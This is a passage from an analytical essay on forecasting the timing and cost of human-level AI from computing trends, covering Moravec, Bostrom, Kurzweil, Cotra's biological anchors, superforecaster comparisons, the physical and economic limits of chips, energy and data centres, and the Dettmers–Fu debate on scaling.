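*T* × log₂ *r* years.

For a worker paid $25 an hour, the loosest standard allows a machine to cost $250,000 an hour. A $1,000 computer that runs non-stop for three years costs about 4 cents an hour, ignoring electricity. The table shows the extra wait after a machine meets the loosest standard, for three doubling times that forecasters have used.

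| Standard | Cost per hour | Doubling every year | Every 2.5 years | Every 4.1 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times the wage | $250,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The wage | $25 | 13 years | 33 years | 54 years |
| A $1,000 computer | $0.04 | 23 years | 57 years | 93 years |

Two people who agree about the brain and about computer prices can therefore give dates most of a century apart. Muehlhauser reports an example from AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting. Using Moravec's method, it found in 2015 that computing power equal to a brain's already cost about $3 an hour. Yet in 2009 Moravec had expected a $1,000 machine with that much power to be another 20 to 30 years away.

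Muehlhauser gave such extrapolations very little weight, partly because most of the AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. He was 70% confident that human-level AI would take between 10 and 120 years.

### Moravec and Bostrom

Moravec estimated when computers would reach 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He observed that their capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. He expected suitable machines in the 2020s if the latest rate continued.

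His figures are enough to check the date. In 1997, a personal computer costing a few thousand dollars could perform about 10⁸ instructions per second. If it cost $2,000, performance per dollar had to double about 21 times before a $1,000 machine could perform 10¹⁴ instructions per second. That would happen by 2018 if it doubled every 12 months, by 2028 if every 18 months, and by 2039 if every two years.

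Moravec was almost exactly right about processing speed, if one FLOP counts as one instruction. In October 2022 Nvidia released the RTX 4090, a graphics card that performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, for $1,599. That is about $875 in the 1998 dollars Moravec used, so $1,000 in those dollars bought roughly 9.5 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, not counting the rest of the computer. However, he also called for 100 terabytes of memory, and the card has 24 gigabytes, less than a four-thousandth of that.

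Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, asked when the world's best supercomputer would match a brain, with no limit on the machine's price. For his lower estimate of the brain's computing power, he used Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second. For his upper estimate, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, which gives about 10¹⁷.

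The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Reaching 10¹⁴ would take about six doublings, and reaching 10¹⁷ about sixteen. Using doubling times of 12 and 18 months, Bostrom estimated that supercomputers would reach 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008 and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. He thought AI researchers might have to wait up to another decade for access to such machines.

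Both predicted dates proved correct. In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴. The American supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018. The later *When Machines Outsmart Humans* used a more cautious doubling time of two years and predicted the upper figure would be reached before 2019, which also fits Summit's date.

Supercomputers are an easier target than cheap computers, though, because a government can make up for slow improvement in chips by buying more of them. Bostrom recognised this in 2000, when he wrote that forecasters should track how much computing a fixed sum such as $100 million buys, since that could grow at a different rate from the speed of individual processors.

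### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain by around 2020. He gave a mathematical argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). It has three steps:

1. The computing power a dollar buys, *V*, is proportional to *W*, people's knowledge of how to build computers.
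2. Computers help people to gain that knowledge, so *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V* multiplied by *N*, the resources spent on computing.
3. *N* itself grows exponentially, as e^(*ct*).

Together these make *W* grow as exp(*a*e^(*ct*)), where *a* and *c* are constants. Its doubling time keeps getting shorter, whereas in ordinary exponential growth it stays the same.

Kurzweil then fitted a curve of this kind to data from twentieth-century machines. If *S* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

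*S* = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00).

For 2023, 3.4 to the power 1.23 is about 4.5. Multiplying by 6 and subtracting 11 gives 16, so $1,000 should have bought 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for one brain. By the same formula, one cent would buy the computing power of one brain in 2037, and $1,000 would buy that of ten billion brains in 2049.

The RTX 4090 cost about $1,050 in 2005 dollars. Depending on the numerical precision, it falls short of Kurzweil's figure for 2023, 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000, by a factor of about 60 to 130. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* also finds a shortfall of a factor of about 100, using Kurzweil's own later data. If the computing power that $1,000 buys doubled every 2.6 years, it would reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2040.

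The curve failed because it assumed that progress would speed up. It implies a doubling time of 14 months in 2005 and 11 months in 2023, but price-performance was improving much more slowly by then. The derivation doesn't allow for knowledge getting harder to find as engineers use up the easier improvements. A forecaster who held Moravec's doubling time at 12 months would also have been too optimistic, but by less.

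AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes Kurzweil's view that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" and that understanding how the brain organises its resources is even more critical.

### Cotra's biological anchors

These early forecasts dealt mainly with running an artificial mind. Moravec expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those inside the robots, but he didn't estimate what the training would cost. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy focused on training in her 2020 report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

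Cotra used comparisons with biology, such as the computing done by one brain over a lifetime or by all brains over the course of evolution, to spread her estimate of the training requirement over many orders of magnitude. A developer can afford the training once

(dollars spent) × (FLOP per dollar) ≥ (FLOP required).

The first two quantities grow over time, and the third shrinks as better algorithms learn more from the same amount of computing. Cotra's best guess was that the necessary computing had about an 8% chance of being affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Her overall median date for transformative AI was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in 2022.

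Cotra used a new standard of affordability, what the richest companies would pay for a single training run. She assumed $1 billion in 2025 and thought $100 billion was possible by 2040, given technology companies' cash reserves and market values. She set a long-run ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output, based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They included 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, though only 31 or 32 of them answered the questions relevant here. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, compared their median answers with Cotra's inputs:

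| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Years for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Most expensive training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
| Years for spending on that run to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Years for algorithms to halve the computing needed | 2–3.5 | 1.6 |

Multiplying spending by FLOP per dollar gives 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Cotra's largest run and 2.5 × 10²⁵ for the superforecasters'. If both sets of trends continued until 2040, Cotra's run would be about 11,000 times as large as theirs. With the superforecasters' answers as inputs, her model gives a median date of around 2090. The difference in projected spending growth contributes more to this result than any other input.

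Many superforecasters started from current training costs and applied a modest multiplier, while Cotra started from what a rich company could eventually pay. Some also expected AI systems to become modular, as a network of specialists would be, so that individual training runs would stay small even if total spending rose.

The superforecasters didn't accept Cotra's whole model either. With their inputs, the model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but in a later survey they put the chance at 3.75%. The survey used a demanding definition of transformative AI, a year in which world output grows by more than 15%.

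### What happened to the inputs

By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of the most expensive training run was already above the superforecasters' figure of $35 million, although Hadshar notes that it was still less than a tenth of Cotra's forecast of $1 billion. Hadshar also found that Epoch AI's estimate of FLOP per dollar was outside the superforecasters' 90% range and closer to Cotra's estimate. Some of the tournament's forecasts relied on outdated data and so predicted future prices higher than those already available.

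However, the superforecasters' question used a chip's retail price, while Cotra assumed that big companies pay two to three times less. Such choices can make the same chip appear to support either forecast. An H100 performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At a purchase price of about $30,000, spread over four years of continuous use at full speed, it provides 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, slightly better than Cotra's forecast. Rented for $2.50 an hour, a typical price in 2025, and used at 40% of its rated speed, it provides 5.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, slightly worse than the superforecasters' forecast.

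Cotra's rate of improvement is better supported. Epoch AI has estimated that the performance per dollar of AI chips grows by about 30% a year, which means it doubles every 2.6 years, close to the 2.5 years she assumed.

Cotra's largest error was underestimating how quickly algorithms would improve. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, assesses her forecast using a report card by John Crox based on Epoch AI's data. She was fairly close on spending and on the price of computing, but she expected algorithms to become around 30% more efficient each year, and they became about 3 times as efficient. Effective computing for training, which counts better algorithms as extra hardware, therefore grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the 3.6 she had forecast. A millionfold increase takes about 11 years at the slower rate and 6 at the faster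 one.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other major part of the model. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed a longer halving time for transformative AI because she expected progress to be slower on a broad goal than on a narrow benchmark. Alexander explains that she should have shortened it instead, because researchers had already found most of the savings on the easy task of matching the old program, while the hardest tasks still had plenty of room for improvement.

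When Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the estimated date for AGI moved to 2030. The correction is convincing for the measurable inputs, but the training requirement is still a guess. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating this requirement is the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model replaces the biological comparisons with scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing used to train it. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, its default settings give a median of 2036, but they only extend past trends and don't represent the staff's own views.

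### The sceptical case

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, require much more than an affordable training run. By 2043, AI would have to do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour, and companies would have to deploy it on a large scale. They list ten conditions, estimate the probability of each one if the earlier ones are met, and multiply:

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.004, or 0.4%.

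Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 16% chance that the hardware to replace one person will cost less than $25 an hour to run, the lowest probability in their forecast. They estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's middle figure. They give an 80% chance that AGI will need computing power within four orders of magnitude of the brain's. They calculate that chips were about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than brains and would improve by at most about two orders of magnitude within 15 years.

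Rental prices give a similar gap. At $2.50 an hour for each H100, 10²⁰ FLOP per second costs $250,000 an hour and 10²¹ costs $2.5 million, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times their target. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ costs $2.50 an hour, and by that estimate the target was met years ago. The lower end of their range, 10²⁰, also just meets the standard of 10,000 times the wage that Muehlhauser discussed.

Their forecast for chips looks reasonable so far. Growth of 30% a year for 15 years multiplies performance per dollar by about 50, which is within their limit of 100. Their estimate of the computing power AGI needs is much more doubtful. A specialist model with 27 billion parameters uses about 3 × 10¹² FLOP per second to write 50 tokens a second, tens of millions of times less than their figure of 10²⁰ for a brain. Such a model can't do everything a person can, but it shows that useful intellectual work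 doesn't require anything close to that much computing power.

The forecast is low mainly because of steps other than hardware prices. If we raise the 16% for hardware prices to 100%, the result rises only to 2.5%. If we also assume that factories can make enough chips and power stations can supply them, which the forecast gives a 46% chance, it rises to about 5%. Most of the remaining doubt concerns algorithms, fast learning, robots, regulation and war. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low number, but they defend the method by arguing that every step is necessary. A network that only has to answer questions doesn't need robots, so a forecast for it should leave that step out.

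### Good hardware forecasts and good predictions

Moravec and Bostrom were the most accurate about hardware, but neither foresaw what people would do with it. Moravec expected his $1,000 machines to go inside human-like robots. The hardware arrived when he predicted, but robots still can't do most manual jobs. Bostrom guessed that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough for engineers to imitate them. Developers instead got much further by training networks on human text, with little help from neuroscience.

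Kurzweil's forecast of the price of computing was about a hundred times too optimistic. His prediction that machines would routinely pass as human in conversation by 2029 relied on that forecast, yet it has turned out fairly close. This is because the power of a $1,000 computer was the wrong measure of what people could afford to use. Thousands of people can take turns on the same data-centre chips, so nobody has to own a machine with the power of a brain.

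Cotra was more accurate than her critics about the connection between computing and ability. She correctly expected progress to come mostly from larger training runs. But her median date was probably too late, because one poorly researched number affected the result more than several good ones. The superforecasters were too cautious about spending, and their view of the consequences can't be settled until much later. Muehlhauser confidently predicted in 2016 that human-level AI would not arrive within ten years. That seems correct by his definition, if only because many of the occupations it covers involve physical work.

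### Why current prices fall at such different speeds

Researchers measure the price of AI in several ways, and their estimates of how fast it is falling range from about 25% to 98% a year. The estimates differ because each method holds something different constant.

Price-performance is the number of operations a chip provides per dollar. If it rises 30% a year, the same calculation costs 23% less each year. This measure doesn't account for better algorithms, which can reduce the number of operations needed.

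In 2025 Epoch AI examined the price per token of the cheapest model that could reach a given score on a test. The price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50. Better chips contributed to the fall, but so did smaller models that match older large ones, more efficient software and competition between sellers. This measure ignores how many tokens a model uses. If a reasoning model costs a fiftieth as much per token but writes ten times as many tokens, the customer's bill falls only by a factor of five.

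In *The Price of Progress* (November 2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that the total cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition, they attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms, the same as the figure in Crox's report card. Multiplying this by the factor of 1.3 from chips gives about 4, which matches the conservative estimate by Genewein and colleagues for a fixed AI workload.

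The next table applies these rates to work that costs $1 million today.

| What stays the same | Cost divided each year by | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|
| The number of operations | 1.3 | $455,000 |
| The workload, with better chips and algorithms | 4 | $15,600 |
| The benchmark score | 5–10 | $1,000–$8,000 |
| The ability, with the same number of tokens | 50 | $8 |

The last figure will apply to few customers. Gundlach and colleagues also found that running benchmarks on the newest models had become more expensive, because those models are larger and reason for longer. A company that always buys the best model may therefore pay more every year, even as older levels of ability become almost free.

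A customer mostly cares about the price of a finished job, which is roughly

(price per token × tokens per attempt) ÷ (share of attempts that succeed).

If an attempt costs $2 and half of attempts succeed, a completed task costs $4 on average, plus the cost of identifying the failures. A better model can lower this total even if each token costs more, because it may need fewer tokens, as the more expensive planner in Cursor's project did. Zhu (August 2026) has tracked the price per completed task over time, but cautions that the series is still too short to support a long extrapolation.

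The fastest of these trends may be the least relevant to a network of specialists. Much of the fall in price comes from small models catching up with large ones on reasoning tests, but Li found that they aren't catching up in recalling obscure facts. A specialist that needs a billion bits of professional knowledge can't shrink tenfold each year and still hold it all. Unless it can look most of that knowledge up, the cost of storing it should fall at a rate closer to that of hardware prices.

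### What the network would cost

At the same H100 prices, the network already meets the wage standard if people use it enough. Running 1,000 separate specialists takes 410 to 1,360 chips. At $2.50 an hour per chip, that costs about $1,000 to $3,400 an hour, or $1.00 to $3.40 per specialist.

A specialist system may take more or less than an hour to do an hour of human work. GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for each hour of human work on METR's software tasks. If the specialists need as many, they would take between 33 minutes and five and a half hours at 50 tokens a second. That would cost between about 60 cents and $19, still below a $25 hourly wage.

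These figures assume that every specialist works all the time. If each one works only a tenth of the day and its chips sit idle the rest of the time, the cost rises to between $6 and $190 per hour of human work. The maritime insurance specialist could then cost more than a human expert, while the patent law specialist might remain cheap. Loading specialists only when a question needs them would avoid much of this waste immediately, whereas hardware would take almost nine years to become ten times cheaper at the current rate.

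Training adds a one-off cost. Training one general model and adapting 1,000 copies would take 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $8.5 million on rented H100s running at 40% of their rated speed. Training every specialist from scratch would cost about $4 billion. Neither figure includes collecting the specialist text, paying experts to check the results or repeating failed runs, which for many fields could easily cost more than the computing.

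By Moravec's standard, the network is still too expensive. Buying the chips would cost $12 million to $41 million, or $12,000 to $41,000 per specialist. If price-performance doubles every 2.6 years, and chips and their memory keep getting cheaper, the hardware for each specialist would fall to $1,000 between about 2036 and 2040.

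## Limits set by energy, chips and diminishing returns

The forecast of a $1,000 specialist assumes that chips will keep improving at today's rate for another 10 to 14 years. Physics probably allows that, but with little margin. Electricity, memory and the rising cost of improving the models are likely to become obstacles before physical limits do.

### Energy per operation

An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule at 16-bit precision, so each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit, which Carlsmith applied to the brain, is more than 200 million times lower. Ordinary chips will stop improving long before they reach it. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated where that will happen for CMOS, the type of transistor circuit in nearly all processors:

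1. A transistor needs more than Landauer's minimum to hold its state reliably against random heat. They allow 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch.
2. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers switches at least 30 transistors. Control logic and other overheads could raise this to 3,000.
3. Each switch also charges a wire, which takes energy in proportion to the wire's length and the square of the voltage. They allow wires as short as 12.5 nanometres, compared with about 240 today, and 0.1 volts instead of about 0.7.
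4. Drawing values at random from these ranges gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule.

The energy needed for multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. That puts the limit at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. The range within one standard deviation is wide, from 40 to 1,000 times.

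Energy efficiency has been doubling about every 2.7 years. At that rate, chips would reach the 40-fold mark around 2037 and the central estimate around 2043, two decades after the H100. The $1,000 specialist, expected between 2036 and 2040, may therefore arrive only just in time.

Three changes to hardware might get past the limit. Reversible circuits would recover most of the stored energy that an ordinary transistor turns into heat whenever it switches. Light could carry data instead of charged wires, and memory could do some of the arithmetic. Ho and colleagues leave all three out of their estimate and describe reversible circuits as very hard to build.

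Energy sets a minimum price for computing, even if chips become almost free. This hardly matters today, because five years of electricity for a $30,000 H100 costs about $3,000. But if Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right that the brain performs at least 10²⁰ FLOP per second, a machine that fast would draw about 340 kilowatts at the CMOS limit with 16-bit precision. Its electricity would cost $34 an hour, which exceeds their $25 target even without the cost of chips. A machine matching Carlsmith's middle figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would draw less than 4 watts at the same limit.

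### Moving data

Most of a chip's energy doesn't have to go into arithmetic. Ho and colleagues give these approximate costs for current hardware, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule):

| Operation | Energy |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit calculation | 0.15 |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 0.6 |
| Reading one bit from main memory | 5 |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1–10 |

Reading a 16-bit number from memory takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times as much energy as calculating with it, because the signal has to charge the whole length of a wire. Transistors use less energy as they shrink, but the energy needed to charge a millimetre of wire at a given voltage has hardly changed since 2007.

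Chips save energy by using each number many times after fetching it. For a specialist with 27 billion parameters and a single user, reading the parameters takes about 1.1 joules per token and the arithmetic takes 0.008. If 100 users share a batch, reading the parameters takes 0.011 joules per token.

Training has the same problem on a larger scale, because thousands of chips have to exchange results. If each chip's share of a calculation is pictured as a cube, the arithmetic is proportional to the cube's volume, and the data the chip has to move is proportional to its surface area. Using eight times as many chips on the same calculation halves the sides of each cube. Each chip then does an eighth of the arithmetic but moves a quarter of the data, which is twice as much data per operation. With enough chips, most of them spend their time waiting for data.

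Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, estimated that this would start to waste a lot of computing at about 10²⁸ FLOP in a three-month run using H100s and ordinary connections. Faster connections that already existed would raise the threshold to about 10³⁰ FLOP.

At about 10³¹ FLOP, delays make a three-month training run impossible even if developers accept a lot of waste. A model can't start on a layer until it has finished the previous one, or start on a batch of text until the previous batch has changed its parameters. If a model has 100 layers and each takes at least 50 microseconds, one batch takes at least 10 milliseconds, forwards and backwards. Three months then allow at most about 780 million batches, however many chips the developer owns. Larger batches would process more text in the same time, but beyond a certain size they add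 little to what the model learns. Wider models with fewer layers would also help. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect both changes to be difficult, and think better connections alone would raise the limit by at most a factor of 100.

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI also finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continues from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest runs will reach 10²⁸ FLOP in mid-2027 and 10³¹ around the end of 2031. Training the 1,000 specialists by adapting one shared model takes 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/2,000 of the 10²⁸ FLOP at which the first losses begin.

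### Electricity, data centres and memory

The largest AI data centres have grown quickly. Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. These are some of the record holders:

| Date | Data centre | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
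| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon, New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| Mid-2026 | Anthropic-Amazon, New Carlisle | 700,000 |

By mid-2026 the New Carlisle data centre had about 1.1 gigawatts of power and had cost $35 billion. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* named SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest data centre. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

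The world's AI chips together needed more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026, The Decoder reported. By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the total at tens of gigawatts, similar to New York state's consumption. The United States alone has about 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity, so the main difficulty is connecting large amounts of power to particular places quickly.

Companies have built data centres faster than forecasters expected. In 2024 Epoch AI's central estimate was that all US data centres would add about 50 gigawatts by 2030. The industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis now expects 50 gigawatts of new data centres in 2027 alone and counts 60 gigawatts under construction, though its figures may not cover the same region as Epoch AI's. Epoch AI (2025) found that a gigawatt site can take two years or less to build. SemiAnalysis is less certain about 2028, and regards a prolonged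 freeze on permits in Texas as the biggest risk to construction in the US.

Money may run short before power does. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was about to exceed the cash their businesses generate. The companies can borrow to spend more, but lenders will want evidence that the data centres earn enough to repay them.

Running a network of specialists depends more on memory than most uses of AI chips do. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI identified high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind beside an AI chip, as one of two bottlenecks in making more chips. The other was advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Nvidia's B300, which by early 2026 brought in most of the company's AI revenue, has 288 gigabytes of this memory, compared with 80 in the older H100. Storing 1,000 specialists of 27 gigabytes each would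 take 94 B300s instead of about 340 H100s.

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index that also counts memory and communication between chips, so those must have improved faster than arithmetic. Even so, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. A network of specialised AI systems would have to compete for the same chips.

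### The Dettmers–Fu exchange

In December 2025 two hardware specialists disagreed about whether limits like these rule out AGI. Tim Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that computing was close to its physical limits. Dan Fu, of the University of California, San Diego, and the company Together AI, replied with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*, which Together AI summarised in its *Research POV* (2025).

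Dettmers claims that the performance of graphics chips per dollar peaked around 2018. Since then, he argues, manufacturers have relied on improvements that can each be made only once, such as special circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and lower precision (first 16 bits, then 8, then 4). Below 4 bits, he expects only trade-offs between memory and speed. Better ways of connecting chips within a rack would still help, but he thought those gains would run out in 2026 or 2027. Improving models takes exponentially more computing, and in his view better chips had been offsetting that growth. Without further chip improvements, he expected scaling to last one or perhaps two more years.

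Fu replied that developers waste most of the computing power they already have. Large training runs often used only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and inference often less than 10%. He added that the models of late 2025 had trained on older hardware, so nobody had yet seen what clusters of 100,000 or more of the latest chips could produce.

The evidence on chips doesn't support Dettmers' strongest claim. Performance per dollar has grown by about 30% a year, or eightfold since 2018. Even if one-off features account for all of this growth, as he could argue, a series of them looks the same as a trend until the ideas run out, and they hadn't run out by November 2026. The growth in capacity for running agents came partly from memory and connections, where he expected progress to end soon. He gave that prediction until 2027, so he may still be right.

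Fu's argument about waste is weaker than it looks, particularly for inference. An H100 running one specialist for a single user leaves more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity idle while it reads parameters from memory. This is the memory limit Dettmers describes, and better code can't recover the idle capacity without more users or faster memory. Training has more room for improvement, but raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would multiply useful compute by five, which is one year's growth in the compute used for the largest runs.

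Dettmers' point that models lag behind hardware has held up better. At 20% of its rated speed, New Carlisle could perform about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, twice what Grok 4 used. Results also improved sharply in 2026. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro held the record on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, with 19%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). That score is hard to reconcile with Dettmers' suggestion that Gemini might mark a plateau.

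The two also meant different things by AGI. Dettmers requires it to do physical work, and much of his pessimism concerns robots, whose training data is expensive to collect. That objection doesn't apply to a network that only answers questions. In a January 2026 debate, they agreed that useful applications mattered more than the label "AGI". The description of The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026) lists a shift towards small, specialised models as something to watch that year.

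### What each improvement costs

Dettmers' rule that steady progress needs exponentially growing resources comes from a pattern researchers have seen in many kinds of model. Error tends to fall as a power of the computing *C* used in training:

error = *a* × *C*^(−*b*).

Halving the error then takes 2^(1/*b*) times as much computing. The table shows the effect for several values of *b*. The third column assumes that computing grows fivefold a year, as it has for the largest training runs. The last column assumes a fixed budget, so computing grows only 30% a year, through better chips.

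| Exponent *b* | Computing needed to halve the error | Years at 5× a year | Years on a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 0.9 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 16 times | 1.7 | 11 |
| 0.11 | 512 times | 3.9 | 24 |
| 0.05 | 1 million times | 8.6 | 53 |

Neil Thompson and colleagues warned in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) that costs like these would soon put important benchmark milestones out of reach if developers carried on as before. In a 2021 article for *IEEE Spectrum*, they gave 0.25 as the theoretical best and about 0.11 as what image recognition had achieved. The last row is Toby Ord's example for language models, whose error in predicting text falls especially slowly.

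The 2020 paper was right about the cost but too pessimistic about the milestones. Companies spent far more than before, and better algorithms reduced the computing needed for a given result. The paper had itself predicted that the expense would push developers towards more efficient methods.

A small reduction in error can also let a model complete much longer tasks. If a model makes a mistake in 1% of steps and can't recover, it completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. Halving the error rate raises that to 61%, and the longest task the model can finish in at least half of its attempts grows from 69 steps to 138. If the error rate keeps halving at regular intervals, the length of task a model can manage grows exponentially, even though each reduction in error is smaller than the last.

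Sara Hooker, a former head of research at the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that adding computing power is becoming a less reliable way to improve models. She emphasises better data, better training methods and more computation when a model answers. She has noted that Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed the older Falcon, with 180 billion.

That comparison exaggerates the difference in computing. Falcon had 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3, but it trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, so Llama 3 took about a fifth as much computing to train. A fivefold reduction in seven months is still impressive, but it doesn't show that scaling has stopped working, because developers can apply better methods to large models too.

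Capability indices show no slowdown so far. Epoch AI's index, which the company says combines benchmarks of very different difficulty, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, slightly faster than the average since late 2024. Over roughly the same period, effective computing for training, which also counts improvements in algorithms, grew about tenfold a year.

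This supports part of both arguments. Each gain of about 15 points takes ten times as much effective computing, which is the exponential growth in resources that Dettmers and Hooker describe. Progress has stayed steady because developers have kept multiplying their resources. The index can't show what will happen when they can no longer do so. Its scale is also arbitrary, so a steady rise could represent growing or shrinking gains in practical usefulness.

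### Whether growth can last until 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI tried to work out how large a training run would be possible by 2030. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* estimated the largest run that each of these constraints would allow:

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power spread over several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
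| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays between steps | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible, using about 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4. That is 5,000 times as much as Meta's Llama 3.1, which needed 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, lower precision to double efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Power would therefore have to grow only about 200-fold, to roughly 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI expected power to become the tightest constraint, followed by chips. Its estimate for delays agrees with Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's, but the two aren't fully independent, because Erdil worked at Epoch AI.

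In a second projection, based on *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Epoch AI expected the leading machine of June 2030 to have 2 million AI chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts (PYMNTS, *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*). Epoch AI assumed that the leading machine's performance would double every nine months, but the single-site record has since doubled every seven months.

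Epoch AI became more confident in September 2025. In *AI in 2030*, it expected growth to continue on every main trend, including investment, data, hardware and energy. The most credible causes of a slowdown it listed were nervous investors, strict regulation and shortages of chips or power.

The figures from 2026 are more mixed. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 400 times as much computing as Grok 4. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, they would reach that size in early 2029. If they grow only as fast as the largest data centres, about 3.3-fold a year, they would reach it in mid-2030. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. At 2.5-fold growth, training runs would not reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP until early 2032, unless one company took a growing share of the world's chips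 or trained for longer.

After that, growth in the computing power used for training depends mainly on spending. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that this growth will be three to four times slower after 2027–2029, when budgets can no longer multiply and any increase has to come from better chips. If growth fell from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year, for example, a tenfold increase would take almost seven years instead of less than two. The post concludes that if the models of around 2030 aren't good enough, the next comparable advance could take decades. It gives little weight to better algorithms, which have contributed about as much as hardware to recent progress.

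### How the limits apply to specialists

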